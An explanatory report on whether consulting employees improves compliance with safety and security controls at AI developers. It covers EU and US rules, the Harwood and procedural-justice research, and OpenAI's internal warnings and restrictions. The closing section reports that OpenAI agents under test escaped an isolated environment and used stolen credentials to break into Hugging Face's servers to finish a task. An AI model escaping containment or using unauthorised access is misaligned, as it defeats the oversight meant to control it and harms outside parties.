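# Insider consultation and compliance with mandatory safety controls at AI developers

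## Mandatory controls at AI developers and the ways staff are consulted

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, require their employees to follow safety and security rules. These rules determine who may read which source code, which engineers must leave their projects to fix security holes, and when a model may go on sale. Here, a mandatory control is a safety or security rule that staff must follow whether or not they agree with it. The employer, a regulator or a court may set it.

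Staff who must follow these controls are well placed to judge them, and also to get around them. A research engineer may know better than the security department which files matter, and can write the script that copies them. This is the reason for consulting staff, which means asking for their views on a control before or after the decision, while someone else makes that decision. Whether consultation makes staff comply more reliably is an open question, and much of the evidence comes from industries far from AI.

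### Safety, staffing and access controls

A safety control blocks a piece of work until a condition is met. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety and security chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), requires a company to complete a full assessment of a model's large-scale risks before putting the model on the market. If the company finds the risks unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again.

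A staffing control fixes how many people, or which people, must do safety or security work. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one person whom NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites without a name. OpenAI has since given a similar figure in public. It put 25% of its product engineers on finding and fixing weaknesses, as the Arabic-language outlet reported in Arab 48's *مخاوف من الوصول إلى معلومات حساسة داخل "أوبن إيه آي"* (2026). (One account has "production" engineers and the other "product" engineers, so the two counts may not cover quite the same people.)

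An access control limits who may enter a place, use a system or see information. OpenAI stores most of its code in one large repository, and sources told reporters that anyone with access to it could view technical details of many projects, including ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI responded that its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*.

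These controls depend on the goodwill of staff to very different degrees. Software can enforce much of an access control by stopping an engineer without permission from opening a file, but it can't make a reluctant engineer look hard for security holes. Safety controls fall in between, since a locked release system can block a launch, but people still have to judge honestly whether the assessment is complete. If consultation improves compliance at all, it should matter most where software can't enforce the control.

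### From notice to co-determination

The table lists several ways staff can have a say in a control, ordered by how much each lets them change the outcome without relying on management's goodwill.

| Form of input | What staff can do | Who decides | Who must reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Learn of the control | Management | Nobody |
| Comment | Give views on a proposal or on a rule in force | Management | Nobody, unless the procedure adds a duty to answer |
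| Advisory committee | Question and recommend through a standing body | Management | Management, if the committee's charter requires it |
| Protected reporting channel | Report a danger or a breach without reprisal | Management, or an outside authority | Whoever runs the channel, if law or policy requires it |
| Right to stop work | Halt a task that they believe dangerous | The worker or safety representative, for the time being | Management, which must deal with the danger or contest the halt |
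| Co-determination | Withhold agreement | Management and staff representatives jointly, or an arbitrator | Both sides, since neither can go ahead alone |

Giving staff notice of a control is not consultation, because nobody asks for their views. Co-determination goes further than consultation because staff representatives share the power to decide, as German works councils do on some workplace rules.

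A statutory reporting channel is stronger than a committee in one respect, because the law may protect the employee who speaks and require the company to respond. But it is also narrower, because an employee normally has to allege a danger or a violation to use it. If a researcher thinks that a new access rule is clumsy and that half the team will be sharing passwords within a month, a committee could take up the complaint, but a statutory channel probably could not. This limit matters a good deal when the aim is a rule that people will follow.

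A right to stop work lets staff call a pause themselves, but it lets them refuse a control imposed by management only if the control itself creates a danger.

The senior-insider channel, through which a senior employee, or a colleague who can reach one, raises a safety concern with executives or the board, does not fit the table. Its effect depends on who raises the concern and who hears it. NDTV reported that OpenAI employees took security concerns to top leaders and the board, and that some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

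Any of the weaker forms of consultation can also become cosmetic, meaning that it cannot change the decision, either because management has already fixed it or because nobody has to answer what staff say. An outsider can check for this without guessing at motives by asking whether staff saw the proposal while it could still change, and whether somebody with authority answered their objections in writing, with reasons. A company that announces a repository lockdown on Monday and holds a listening session on Thursday fails the first test. Consultation after the announcement can still be real if management is willing to revise the rule, but then an outsider should be able to find the revisions.

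### Acceptance, compliance and harm

People who claim that consultation "works" may mean that staff accept a control, that staff follow it, or that it reduces harm. Any of these can happen without the others. An engineer may think a ban on shared accounts is sensible and still lend a colleague a login before a deadline. Another may resent the ban but obey it because the system leaves no choice. Even if everyone at the company obeys the ban, a thief may steal data by a route it doesn't cover.

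Acceptance is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. Anonymous surveys do this better than signed ones. In the EU code, Samwald and colleagues' examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous survey findings that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the company's safety framework, the document that sets out its safeguards. These findings are useful, but a regulator can't use them to determine whether anyone follows the rules.

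The best evidence of compliance comes from observing what staff do or the records their actions leave. For an access control, that means login records, alerts when someone copies a file to an unapproved device, and regular checks of who still has permission. The code's security appendix lists the alerts and checks but not the login records. It sets a maximum of six months between checks on people and software with access to a model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training, which a thief would most want). It also lists break-in attempts by authorised testers and periodic "integrity testing" of personnel. For a staffing control, an auditor can compare the order with how many security fixes the engineers completed and how much of their week they spent working for their old team. For a safety control, the auditor can compare the date the assessment was finished with the launch date.

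A good measure of compliance has to detect workarounds, which a count of refusals would miss because staff evade the control without openly refusing it. For example, a team under a training pause might relabel a training run as a test, or an engineer without access to a design document might ask a friend to paste it into a chat.

Questionnaires are a poor way to detect breaches of security rules. An employee who admits to a breach may be admitting to grounds for dismissal, and some people break rules without knowing it. Studies of consultation have a further problem if the same questionnaire asks staff whether management listened to them and whether they follow the rules. Employees who think well of the company will tend to say yes to both, so the answers will correlate even if consultation changed nobody's conduct.

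Companies also report on their own compliance. The EU code requires each signatory to assess its adherence to its safety framework, including any instances of non-adherence and the reasons for them. This is useful, but a company that does not look for workarounds will honestly report that it found none.

Harm is the outcome that matters most and the hardest to measure, because the worst events are rare. Suppose a company would suffer a successful theft once every five years on average, and a new access control halves that rate. If the thefts are independent of one another, the chance of going ten years without one is about 37% with the control and about 14% without it. Ten years without a theft would therefore be only weak evidence that the control works. Counts of lesser incidents build up faster, but they can mislead because a company whose staff trust the reporting system may record more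 incidents than one whose staff keep quiet. For most controls, the realistic evidence is observed compliance plus a separate argument that the rule blocks a real route to harm.

### What the law requires inside the firm

Recent AI rules protect insiders who report dangers but do not give them a say in the controls. Neither the whistleblower section of California's SB 53 nor the EU code's measures on governance and security require developers to consult staff before imposing a control. The four commitments in the White House accord of September 2026 include no such duty, and no published comparison cited here identifies one in New York's RAISE Act. General employment law may still require consultation in some countries.

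California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, the act covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. It puts heavier duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against people inside the firm as well as outside it. A company's access rules can therefore become legally enforceable once it publishes them.

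The provisions on staff are mainly in the Labor Code, which, in the text at FindLaw, forbids a developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. A developer must tell covered employees of these rights, either through a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year. A large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. It must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and the actions it has taken. It must also share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director accused in the report.

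Someone must therefore reply, which most suggestion schemes don't require. But the channel is for allegations of grave danger or illegality, and the threshold is high. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which could include everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team. Contractors are not covered, although AI companies often hire them to test models.

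LawAI also found that employees need only good faith to report through the internal channel, but need "reasonable cause to believe" to be protected from retaliation. An honest employee with little evidence could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under that section if the company discovered their name and punished them. The Labor Commissioner's fine for retaliation is capped at $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company of this size. A lawsuit is the stronger threat because once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

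The most useful protection for compliance may be California's older and broader one, which covers any employee who reports a breach of law to the authorities. A developer that ignores its own published framework now breaks the law, so an ordinary engineer who sees colleagues bypass a safeguard in the framework is protected when reporting it, even if the report contradicts the company's account of itself. According to PolicyRisk, from January 2027 the Attorney General will publish a yearly summary of covered employees' reports in anonymous, aggregate form. The public will therefore learn little of the detail.

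The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission presents it as one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act, and lists xAI as a signatory to the safety and security chapter only. Meta declined to sign and must show compliance by other means.

The chapter's Measure 8.3 commits signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture". It gives examples of such a culture: leaders explain the safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about large-scale risk, staff use the internal reporting channels and the company acts on their reports, workers hear about the whistleblower policy every year, and nobody suffers for taking well-founded information to the authorities. Kodama and Chen tell laboratory staff that signatories are "required" to allow challenge of risk decisions and to maintain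 channels for concerns. This overstates the text, which calls these items "examples of indicators", so signatories must promote the culture but have some latitude in how they do it.

The closest the chapter comes to consultation is allowing people to challenge a decision. This falls short because a company can allow challenges without seeking anyone's view or responding to it. Samwald and colleagues require a company to describe whether, and by what process, input from external actors, including governments, influences its decision to go ahead with a model. They do not require the same for input from the company's own employees.

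The security appendix adds to the demands on those employees. It calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could reach unreleased parameters, and for limits on how many people have the least restricted access. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another if it can justify how the substitute meets the same objective. This leaves open real decisions about how a control works day to day, and developers could consult staff on them.

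New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to California's SB 53, except that it has a more detailed framework and a deadline of 72 hours, rather than 15 days, for reporting incidents. Neither difference concerns consultation. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law already goes further than California's, since it extends to contractors and covers dangers to public safety as well as breaches of law.

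**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page commitment. It is voluntary (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The passages in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* commit each company to four layers of checks: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that ensures the controls operate, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. The second and fourth layers give the insiders who run and check the controls a line to the board. The accord gives engineers who only have to work under the controls no line to the board or to anyone else.

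## What experiments show about being consulted and following rules

Consultation could improve compliance in at least four ways. Staff may obey a control because they think management decided on it fairly. They may know where the control will fail and warn management in time. They may follow a rule because they helped to set it. Or they may point out needless work and have less reason to look for a workaround once management removes it.

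A company deciding how to consult needs to know which of these factors it is relying on. If fairness alone is enough, management can listen, change nothing and still get better compliance. Information and reduced burden help only if management changes the rule. Commitment may require more than consultation, because people have the most reason to feel bound by a decision they helped make. The most famous experiment on the subject changed several of these factors at once.

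### The Harwood pyjama factory

In 1947 managers at the Harwood pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia, made small changes to some workers' jobs. Workers there had long disliked such changes. Lester Coch, the personnel manager, and John French, a psychologist, wanted to know whether workers would resist a change less if they took part in it. They published the results in 1948, and management writers have cited them ever since.

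*Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* (Desmond and Wilson, 2018) describes the design. In each case managers changed the job and set a new piece rate (the pay for each finished item). They called a control group of 18 pressers into the office, told them competition made the change necessary and let them ask questions. A second group, of 13 pyjama folders, received more information and chose representatives to help design the new job and set the rate. In two smaller groups, of eight and seven workers, everyone took part directly.

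Members of the control group restricted their output, showed hostility to the supervisor and filed grievances over the new rate. Three of the 18, or 17%, left within 40 days. Output fell at once to about two-thirds of its earlier level and stayed there for a month, according to Learn2Reinvent's *What One Pajama Factory Story Can Teach Us About Resistance to Change* (2019), a blog post and so a weak source. In the groups where everyone took part, output rose to about 15% above its level before the change, according to French's own later account, which Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen quote in *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organisational Action Research*. French added that staff turnover and hostility to management both fell as participation rose.

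If both output figures are right, the workers who took part ended more than 70% ahead of the control group, relative to each group's starting level. This is a very large effect for a few meetings, and there are several reasons to doubt that the meetings caused all of it.

One limitation is that Coch and French's experiment covered only 46 workers. One fewer resignation would have cut the control group's rate from 17% to 11%. People who work side by side also influence one another, so the workers' results were not independent. The experiment effectively compared four groups, one without participation, one with representatives and two with full participation.

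The groups also differed before the experiment began. The control group pressed pyjamas, while the group with representatives folded them. Desmond and Wilson point out that Lewin had already singled out the pressers as a close-knit group that held its output to 50 units a day. Because the pressers already restricted their output, they were a poor baseline for measuring resistance.

Managers gave the control group a plain statement about competition, but they showed the other groups two matching garments and told them that the 1947 one sold for half the price of the 1946 one. Participation therefore came with a much more vivid argument for the change. That argument was questionable, because consumer prices in the United States rose by 17% between June 1946 and March 1947. The workers had no union official in the room, and Desmond and Wilson think that one with access to industry figures would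 have found no general fall in prices.

Coch and French had evidence against the idea that their pressers were simply difficult people. After 32 days, management scattered the control group around the factory. Two and a half months later it brought 13 of them back together for a new pressing job of similar difficulty, with full participation, and they soon reached the target. This is probably the most persuasive part of the study, since it compares the same people under both methods. But these workers had seen their group broken up after it resisted. They may have regarded that as a punishment, and if so, fear of another break-up would also explain why they cooperated.

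The published paper barely mentions that the workers had a union. The International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union had reached an agreement with the company on 31 December 1946 that gave it authority to negotiate piece rates. William Gomberg, who headed the union's engineering section, later wrote that the union did not know the experiment was taking place. Alfred Marrow, the factory's owner, thought this improbable but conceded that the company had not announced the research and had run it as part of normal plant procedure.

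Gomberg also described growing tension that ended in a stoppage, which Marrow blamed on a quarrel within the union. Desmond and Wilson do not claim to settle which account is right, but the basic objection holds either way. Managers invited small groups of workers to help set piece rates just after the workforce had chosen someone else to bargain over them. A company can use consultation to bypass its employees' representatives, and the people in the meeting may not realise it.

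The research at Harwood had produced mixed results even before 1947. Alex Bavelas, another of Lewin's students, ran an experiment from December 1942 to August 1943 in which workers decided their output as a group, and Lewin reported a substantial and permanent gain. But by February 1944 production at the factory was falling quite steeply. French then tried to repeat the experiment and admitted that he got "very different" results, which he blamed on his own inexperience as a democratic leader. That may be true, but the same kind of explanation could be used to defend any theory against a failed replication.

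French, Israel and Ås tested worker participation at a Norwegian factory and published their results in 1960. The workers there had a union, which the experimenters kept informed, as they did in later trials at other Harwood plants. Desmond and Wilson say that these experiments were less successful in proving their hypotheses, and suggest that this is why far fewer people have heard of them. Gomberg, who did not object to the later trials, thought participation produced rather little. Participation may add less where workers already have a union to speak for them, though nobody designed the studies to test that.

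In a recent review of resistance to change, Warrick (2025) still presents the original Harwood experiment as evidence that the degree of participation mattered more than personal factors. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size should not guide expectations of a new security rule.

### Commitment requires a decision

To explain why participation worked, Lewin argued that motivation alone does not change what people do, and that a decision is needed to turn motivation into action. He thought a decision made in a few minutes could affect conduct for months, partly because people tend to stick to what they have decided and partly because they feel committed to their group. Bavelas tested the corollary that discussion is not enough unless it ends in a democratic decision.

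If Lewin was right, much of what companies call consultation should produce little commitment. At Harwood, workers in the full-participation groups designed their new jobs and set their new rates, which goes beyond consultation. An AI developer that collects comments on a draft access rule but has its security department write the final version alone shouldn't expect the same result.

Harwood also shows that workers may be given little to decide. Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen stress that the workers decided on methods, while top management fixed the goal in advance. French himself wrote that a psychologist in industry had to work within management's major goals. Desmond and Wilson find no sign that the researchers would have changed those goals if a group had chosen a lower target, and they regard this as manipulation.

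The same arrangement is easier to defend for a security control. A company may have good reason to refuse a vote on whether to protect its model weights, or parameters. It can still let a research team choose between, say, a short review every morning and a longer one each Friday, if the two are equally safe. Lewin's theory suggests that the team would keep to the schedule it chose, but gives no reason to expect the team to feel bound by the parts of the rule it had no say in.

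### What workers know about the job

Participation may also have worked at Harwood because the workers knew things their managers did not. Before the wartime experiments, Bavelas met a small group of the most productive machine operators for half an hour several times a week to discuss what was holding production back. People doing the same job often used different methods, and the group compared their merits. The operators also identified changes that management would have to make, and the company accepted them.

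These meetings seem to have helped with falling productivity. It is impossible to say how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from the operators' pleasure at being asked. Bavelas had also picked the best operators, who were likely to have the best ideas and perhaps the least to complain about. A security team that consults only its most careful engineers would learn how the rule works for them, but little about where everyone else will bypass it.

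A committee of managers and workers at Harwood shows more clearly what information management can gain from consultation. Top management first rejected the proposal because it feared that a committee might stir up trouble and bring in a union. It later agreed on condition that the committee not deal with wages and hours. French, who came to run the committee, wrote that management had previously been unaware of workers' needs and little inclined to meet those that seemed unrelated to production.

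Early on, the workers' representatives asked for one minute of silent prayer each day for members of the armed forces. Management disliked losing the time but eventually agreed to five minutes on one day a week, which is the same total over a five-day week with one interruption instead of five. In this small example, both sides learned which part of the request the other cared about, and the arrangement changed, which a survey of feelings about management would miss. The committee later discussed wages, overtime and holidays too.

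For AI developers, the information argument is probably the most practical one, because it doesn't depend on how staff feel. If an engineer explains that a new permission system will lock the on-call team out at night, and the security department fixes the problem, fewer people will need to share passwords, whether or not they heard about the consultation.

### Fairness and rule-following at work

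Research on fairness addresses the question of who obeys rules more directly than Harwood does. In 2005, Tom Tyler and Steven Blader, both then at New York University, asked whether employees follow rules because they expect to be caught if they break them or because they think they ought to follow them. They called the first approach command-and-control and the second self-regulatory. They split the sense of "ought" into a judgment about whether those in charge are legitimate, meaning entitled to make the rules, and a judgment about whether the organisation's values match the employee's own.

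In an article for New York University's Stern School of Business, Tyler and Blader described two studies. The first used 540 confidential questionnaires from one division of a multinational bank, where staff had worked for 13 years on average. Respondents rated, on a scale from one to six, how often they followed their supervisor's policies, how often they neglected work rules, and how often they followed policies when nobody would know whether they did. They call this last behavior deference, and it is the kind of compliance a company most needs when software can't enforce a control.

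The bank employees' judgments about legitimacy and values predicted rule-following better than their expectations of detection and punishment did. Tyler and Blader acknowledged an obvious weakness, which is that the same people described both their attitudes and their conduct. The questions also overlap. One legitimacy item asked whether disobeying a supervisor is seldom justified, and people who agree with that will naturally say that they follow their supervisor's policies. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

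The second study drew on a large sample of employees from many American companies and industries. Legitimacy and shared values were again associated with all three kinds of behaviour, and legitimacy seemed to matter somewhat more. This time, employees' expectation of being caught also mattered for all three. When Tyler and Blader compared the two approaches as a whole, the self-regulatory one did better at promoting deference and preventing rule-breaking. Contrary to their prediction, command-and-control did better at producing ordinary compliance.

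That exception deserves more attention than the main finding. If a company wants researchers to complete a visible step, such as filing an assessment before a launch, checking that they do it may be more effective than persuading them to support it. Attitudes should matter more for actions nobody checks, such as reporting a security hole.

Tyler and Blader concluded from the research as a whole that command-and-control generally had the weaker influence. To address the problem of self-reports, they also obtained supervisors' ratings for many of the employees in the second study. These ratings improve on self-reports but are least useful for deference, because a supervisor can hardly rate what an employee does when no supervisor will find out.

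Neither study gave some employees a say and withheld it from others, so the link to consultation depends on procedural justice. *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings* (Tyler, 2005) argues that the fairness of procedures at work is the main influence on employees' views of legitimacy and values, which in turn influence whether they follow rules. If consultation makes procedures seem fairer, it should improve compliance. But this reasoning relies on a series of associations. Any of them might not hold, and a general liking for the employer could produce them all by itself. Tyler also noted that not all the evidence supported procedural justice, and cited research on compliance in fisheries as an exception.

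There is some experimental evidence for the start of the chain. The thesis *Action or opportunity* reports a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates that varied whether they had an opportunity to speak. Having the opportunity predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but using it did not. Students in a laboratory have little at stake and can't be dismissed for what they say, so the result may not carry over to employees. If it does, a company should not judge a consultation only by how many people turned up, because an open invitation might also reassure many who ignore it.

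A fair procedure may improve people's view of the institution that made a rule, as well as their acceptance of the rule. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed earlier research in *An integrative framework* and wrote that people's satisfaction with the result of a decision depends more on whether the result is fair, while their view of the institution depends more on whether the procedure was fair. An engineer who loses access to a repository after a proper hearing may still hate the restriction but think better of the security department. That could help compliance, since the same department will issue the next rule and ask staff to report breaches of this one. A survey that measured only whether staff liked the restriction would miss this effect.

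### When consultation backfires

If the opportunity to speak is enough to make people feel fairly treated, managers might be tempted to offer it and ignore the answers. In *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting*, De Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012) use the term pseudo voice for an opportunity to speak offered by managers who do not intend to consider what employees say, and proposed that it does harm when employees recognize that intent.

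Their results, as reported in the blog post *Offering pseudo opportunities for expression to employees leads to conflict* (2011), support the warning. Pseudo voice led to employees withholding their views and to conflict at work. Some of the causation could run the other way, because people in a team that is already fighting may be quicker to conclude that nobody listens to them. Still, both outcomes would be bad for a company with a security rule to enforce, and an employee who has stopped talking will not report that a colleague has found a way around it.

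The same post reports that managers admitted to disregarding employees' views more than the employees suspected. Pseudo voice can therefore work for a while, which helps explain why managers keep using it.

A related danger, which psychologists call the frustration effect, is that people who speak and still get a bad result can end up more resentful than people who never had the chance to speak. Consultation raises their expectations, so they then feel wronged by the refusal as well as by the rule.

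These findings are compatible with the benefits of an opportunity to speak, because those benefits depend on whether employees believe that speaking could make a difference. Some will wrongly trust a consultation that cannot change anything, and others will wrongly dismiss an honest one because earlier ones were empty. A meeting held after a decision can also make employees feel fairly treated if they think that management might still revise the rule or at least owes them an explanation. If they discover that management never read the notes from the meeting, the benefit is likely to disappear, and the company may be worse off than if it had just announced the rule.

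This makes cosmetic consultation especially unlikely to work at an AI developer. Software engineers can often see when the code enforcing a new access rule was written, so they can tell whether management asked for their views too late to influence it.

The idea of pseudo voice is incomplete because it depends on what managers intend. A security chief may mean to weigh every objection without knowing that the legal department has already promised the rule to a regulator. Employees' objections will change nothing whether or not the chief is sincere, and employees can't tell whether he or she is. The better safeguard is to tell them at the start which parts of a control are fixed and ask only about the rest, which limits their expectations and therefore their disappointment.

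Wider research on employees speaking up gives no reason to assume that the benefits usually outweigh the harms. Bashshur and a co-author reviewed the effects on individuals, groups and whole organisations separately and found them mixed, despite the conventional wisdom that speaking up is good for organisations.

### The cost of obeying a rule

People also break rules they consider fair, because following them takes time. Security researchers use the term "compliance budget" for the limited effort staff will put into following security rules before they start to skip steps. On this view, each new control uses up some of that effort, so a pointless form can lead people to neglect a useful one.

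The logic fits an older account of rule-breaking. *Why and How Do Employees Break and Bend Confidential Information Protection Rules?* sets out the theory that people break rules until the gain from doing so no longer exceeds the expected penalty. It contrasts this with the self-regulatory view, on which people internalise a rule and follow it without any threat. The two can go into one simple inequality. An employee breaks a rule when

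b > p × c + m

where b is the benefit of breaking it, p is the chance of detection, c is the cost of punishment and m is the employee's own reluctance. Monitoring raises p. Fair treatment and commitment, if they work, raise m, and an insulting consultation lowers it. Removing needless work lowers b, and it does so for every employee, including those with no reluctance at all. Real people do not calculate like this at their desks, but the inequality shows why a company might get further by shortening a procedure than by explaining it again.

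Suppose an AI developer requires approval each time a researcher opens a protected repository. Each approval takes the researcher ten minutes, and 300 researchers each need six a day. These 1,800 requests take 300 staff-hours a day, or an hour per researcher. Management then consults the researchers and learns that 80% of the requests touch nothing sensitive. Exempting those would leave 360 requests a day, which would take 60 staff-hours, or 12 minutes per researcher.

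This saving would offset a good deal of consultation. If all 300 researchers spent two hours discussing the rule, the company would recover the time in two and a half working days.

The true saving may be larger, because the example leaves out approvers' time and the work lost to broken concentration. It would be smaller if researchers do other work while they wait. The calculation also depends on people having obeyed the original rule. If half of them were already borrowing a colleague's access, the exemption would save less time than calculated, but it might bring those people back within the rule.

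The biggest omission is the risk of exempting sensitive files from approval by mistake. Researchers who stand to save 48 minutes a day are not neutral judges of what is sensitive, and they may believe a file is harmless because they use it every day. Some files reveal little separately but a great deal together, which is hard for an individual researcher to notice. Once everyone knows which requests go through without approval, a thief will try to make a request look like one of them.

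The exemption would let 1,440 requests a day through unchecked. If even one in a thousand is sensitive, somebody would open sensitive material without approval more than once a day on average.

Checking a sample gives limited assurance. If reviewers draw 300 of the exempt, supposedly harmless requests at random and find nothing sensitive, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%, which could still mean 14 sensitive requests a day. To lower that limit to one a day, they would need to check about 4,300 requests, or three full days of exempt requests, and find nothing sensitive. For a repository that holds model weights, a company might reasonably decide that no exemption is worth the risk.

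Where an exemption makes sense, researchers can propose it, but somebody who gains no time from it should decide. It's also better to exempt a fixed category than to let each team leader make exceptions. If one team leader readily grants requests and another insists on all six approvals a day, researchers will soon learn to ask the first. Borry et al. (2018), in *Formalization and consistency heighten organizational rule following*, argue that people are more likely to follow rules that are in writing and that managers apply consistently. A published list of exempt folders would meet that description.

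## OpenAI: staff warnings, new restrictions and three dismissals

For years OpenAI employees warned their managers that too many people could see too much of the company's work. In 2026 OpenAI tightened its controls within a few months, then fired three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. Before these events, staff had several ways to raise a concern, but most of these channels let management decide whether and how to respond.

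### The bodies that oversee safety

After their dismissal, Korbak, Wang and Balesni used *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to raise their objections with the bodies they said were responsible for safety oversight: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, has the most power. It governs safety and security practices at both the foundation, which is a nonprofit, and the operating company the foundation controls. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee also has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. When OpenAI created the committee in 2024, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and senior staff such as the head of security. Altman left that September,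 and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

Kolter said in an interview published by Fortune (2025) that his remit covers ordinary safety and security problems in widely used AI systems as well as threats to human existence. California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new business structure in October 2025. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says the two states won 20 concessions. It thinks the most important is that the new company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. A director should therefore be able to justify delaying a profitable model for safety reasons, but that concession doesn't require anyone to hear from staff first.

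Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. He knows the company's work well, but as a director he does not have to follow its access rules. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The committee's handling of staff concerns is hard to judge by that standard. Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents by the time Christiano joined.

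Because the Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI staff, it is the closest thing the company has to a consultative body, a standing committee that advises on controls but doesn't decide them. But its members are not necessarily the people whom a control burdens most. A senior safety researcher, for example, may not know how a new approval step would slow down an engineer on night duty. None of the OpenAI documents cited here lists the Mission Advisory Council's members, defines its powers or explains how an employee could bring a matter to it.

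OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* of 16 September 2026 gives ordinary employees the clearest reporting route. It covers models that act against their goals, instructions or safety limits. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the procedure. Any employee may flag a case to the safety and alignment teams, who investigate it and consider whether to disclose it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within 12. It set no timetable for complex cases, where an employee's report may matter most.

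An engineer who finds a new access rule unworkable can't use this route, because no model has misbehaved. The engineer must persuade a manager or use the senior-insider channel, where an answer isn't guaranteed.

### Warnings before the summer of 2026

Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, some staff were warning internally that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about its technology relatively easily. Five people familiar with the company's practices described these warnings to Reuters, in a story that NDTV carried.

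In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo about the danger that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members later that year, after a hacker had taken details about the company's GPT-4 model. (OpenAI said that the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.)

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that they were dismissed for allegedly leaking information, but that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner says the company told him that it fired him, rather than giving him a warning, because of the security memo. The blogger thezvi reported in *OpenAI #8* having seen no denial of this, but that is weak evidence because companies often decline to discuss dismissals.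 Whatever the real reason, colleagues who believed his account had reason to hesitate before taking a security concern to the board.

Staff also caused some of the weaknesses. OpenAI researchers test new models in sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain a model's actions. Three people told Reuters the company had not done regular security reviews of these and other internal tools. Employees often modified the tools to suit their work, and the changes were not always checked for security problems. The employees probably weren't trying to evade a control, but their changes may have had much the same effect. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

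A more specific warning came in 2026. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, reports that months before the company's agents attacked outside systems, two employees e-mailed top executives with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives ignored them, according to the article, which was published by *The New York Times*. The newspaper viewed the messages. A summary above the article gives release deadlines as the reason, but it is labelled "AI generated" and deserves less weight than the reporting.

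The e-mails are stronger evidence than the anonymous recollections because they predate the attack and reporters could read them. They don't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. A large company receives many warnings, and after a disaster reporters naturally look for the ones that came true.

Still, it is hard to argue that OpenAI's management lacked information, because staff had described wide internal access as a danger for years before the company restricted it. One of the main arguments for consulting insiders is that they know where a control will fail, and at OpenAI some of them volunteered that knowledge. But nobody had a duty to reply to them. If an executive had been required to answer the two e-mails in writing, with reasons, the company might still have gone ahead with the tests, but someone would have had to take responsibility for the choice.

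OpenAI disputes that it neglects security. Its spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company invests heavily in security because it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, argued that competition is so tense that AI leaders across the industry can't give up speed for security.

### Controls after the Hugging Face attack

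In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped from an isolated environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were seeking information they needed to complete a task. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on agents, better-isolated test environments and faster intervention when a model misbehaves.

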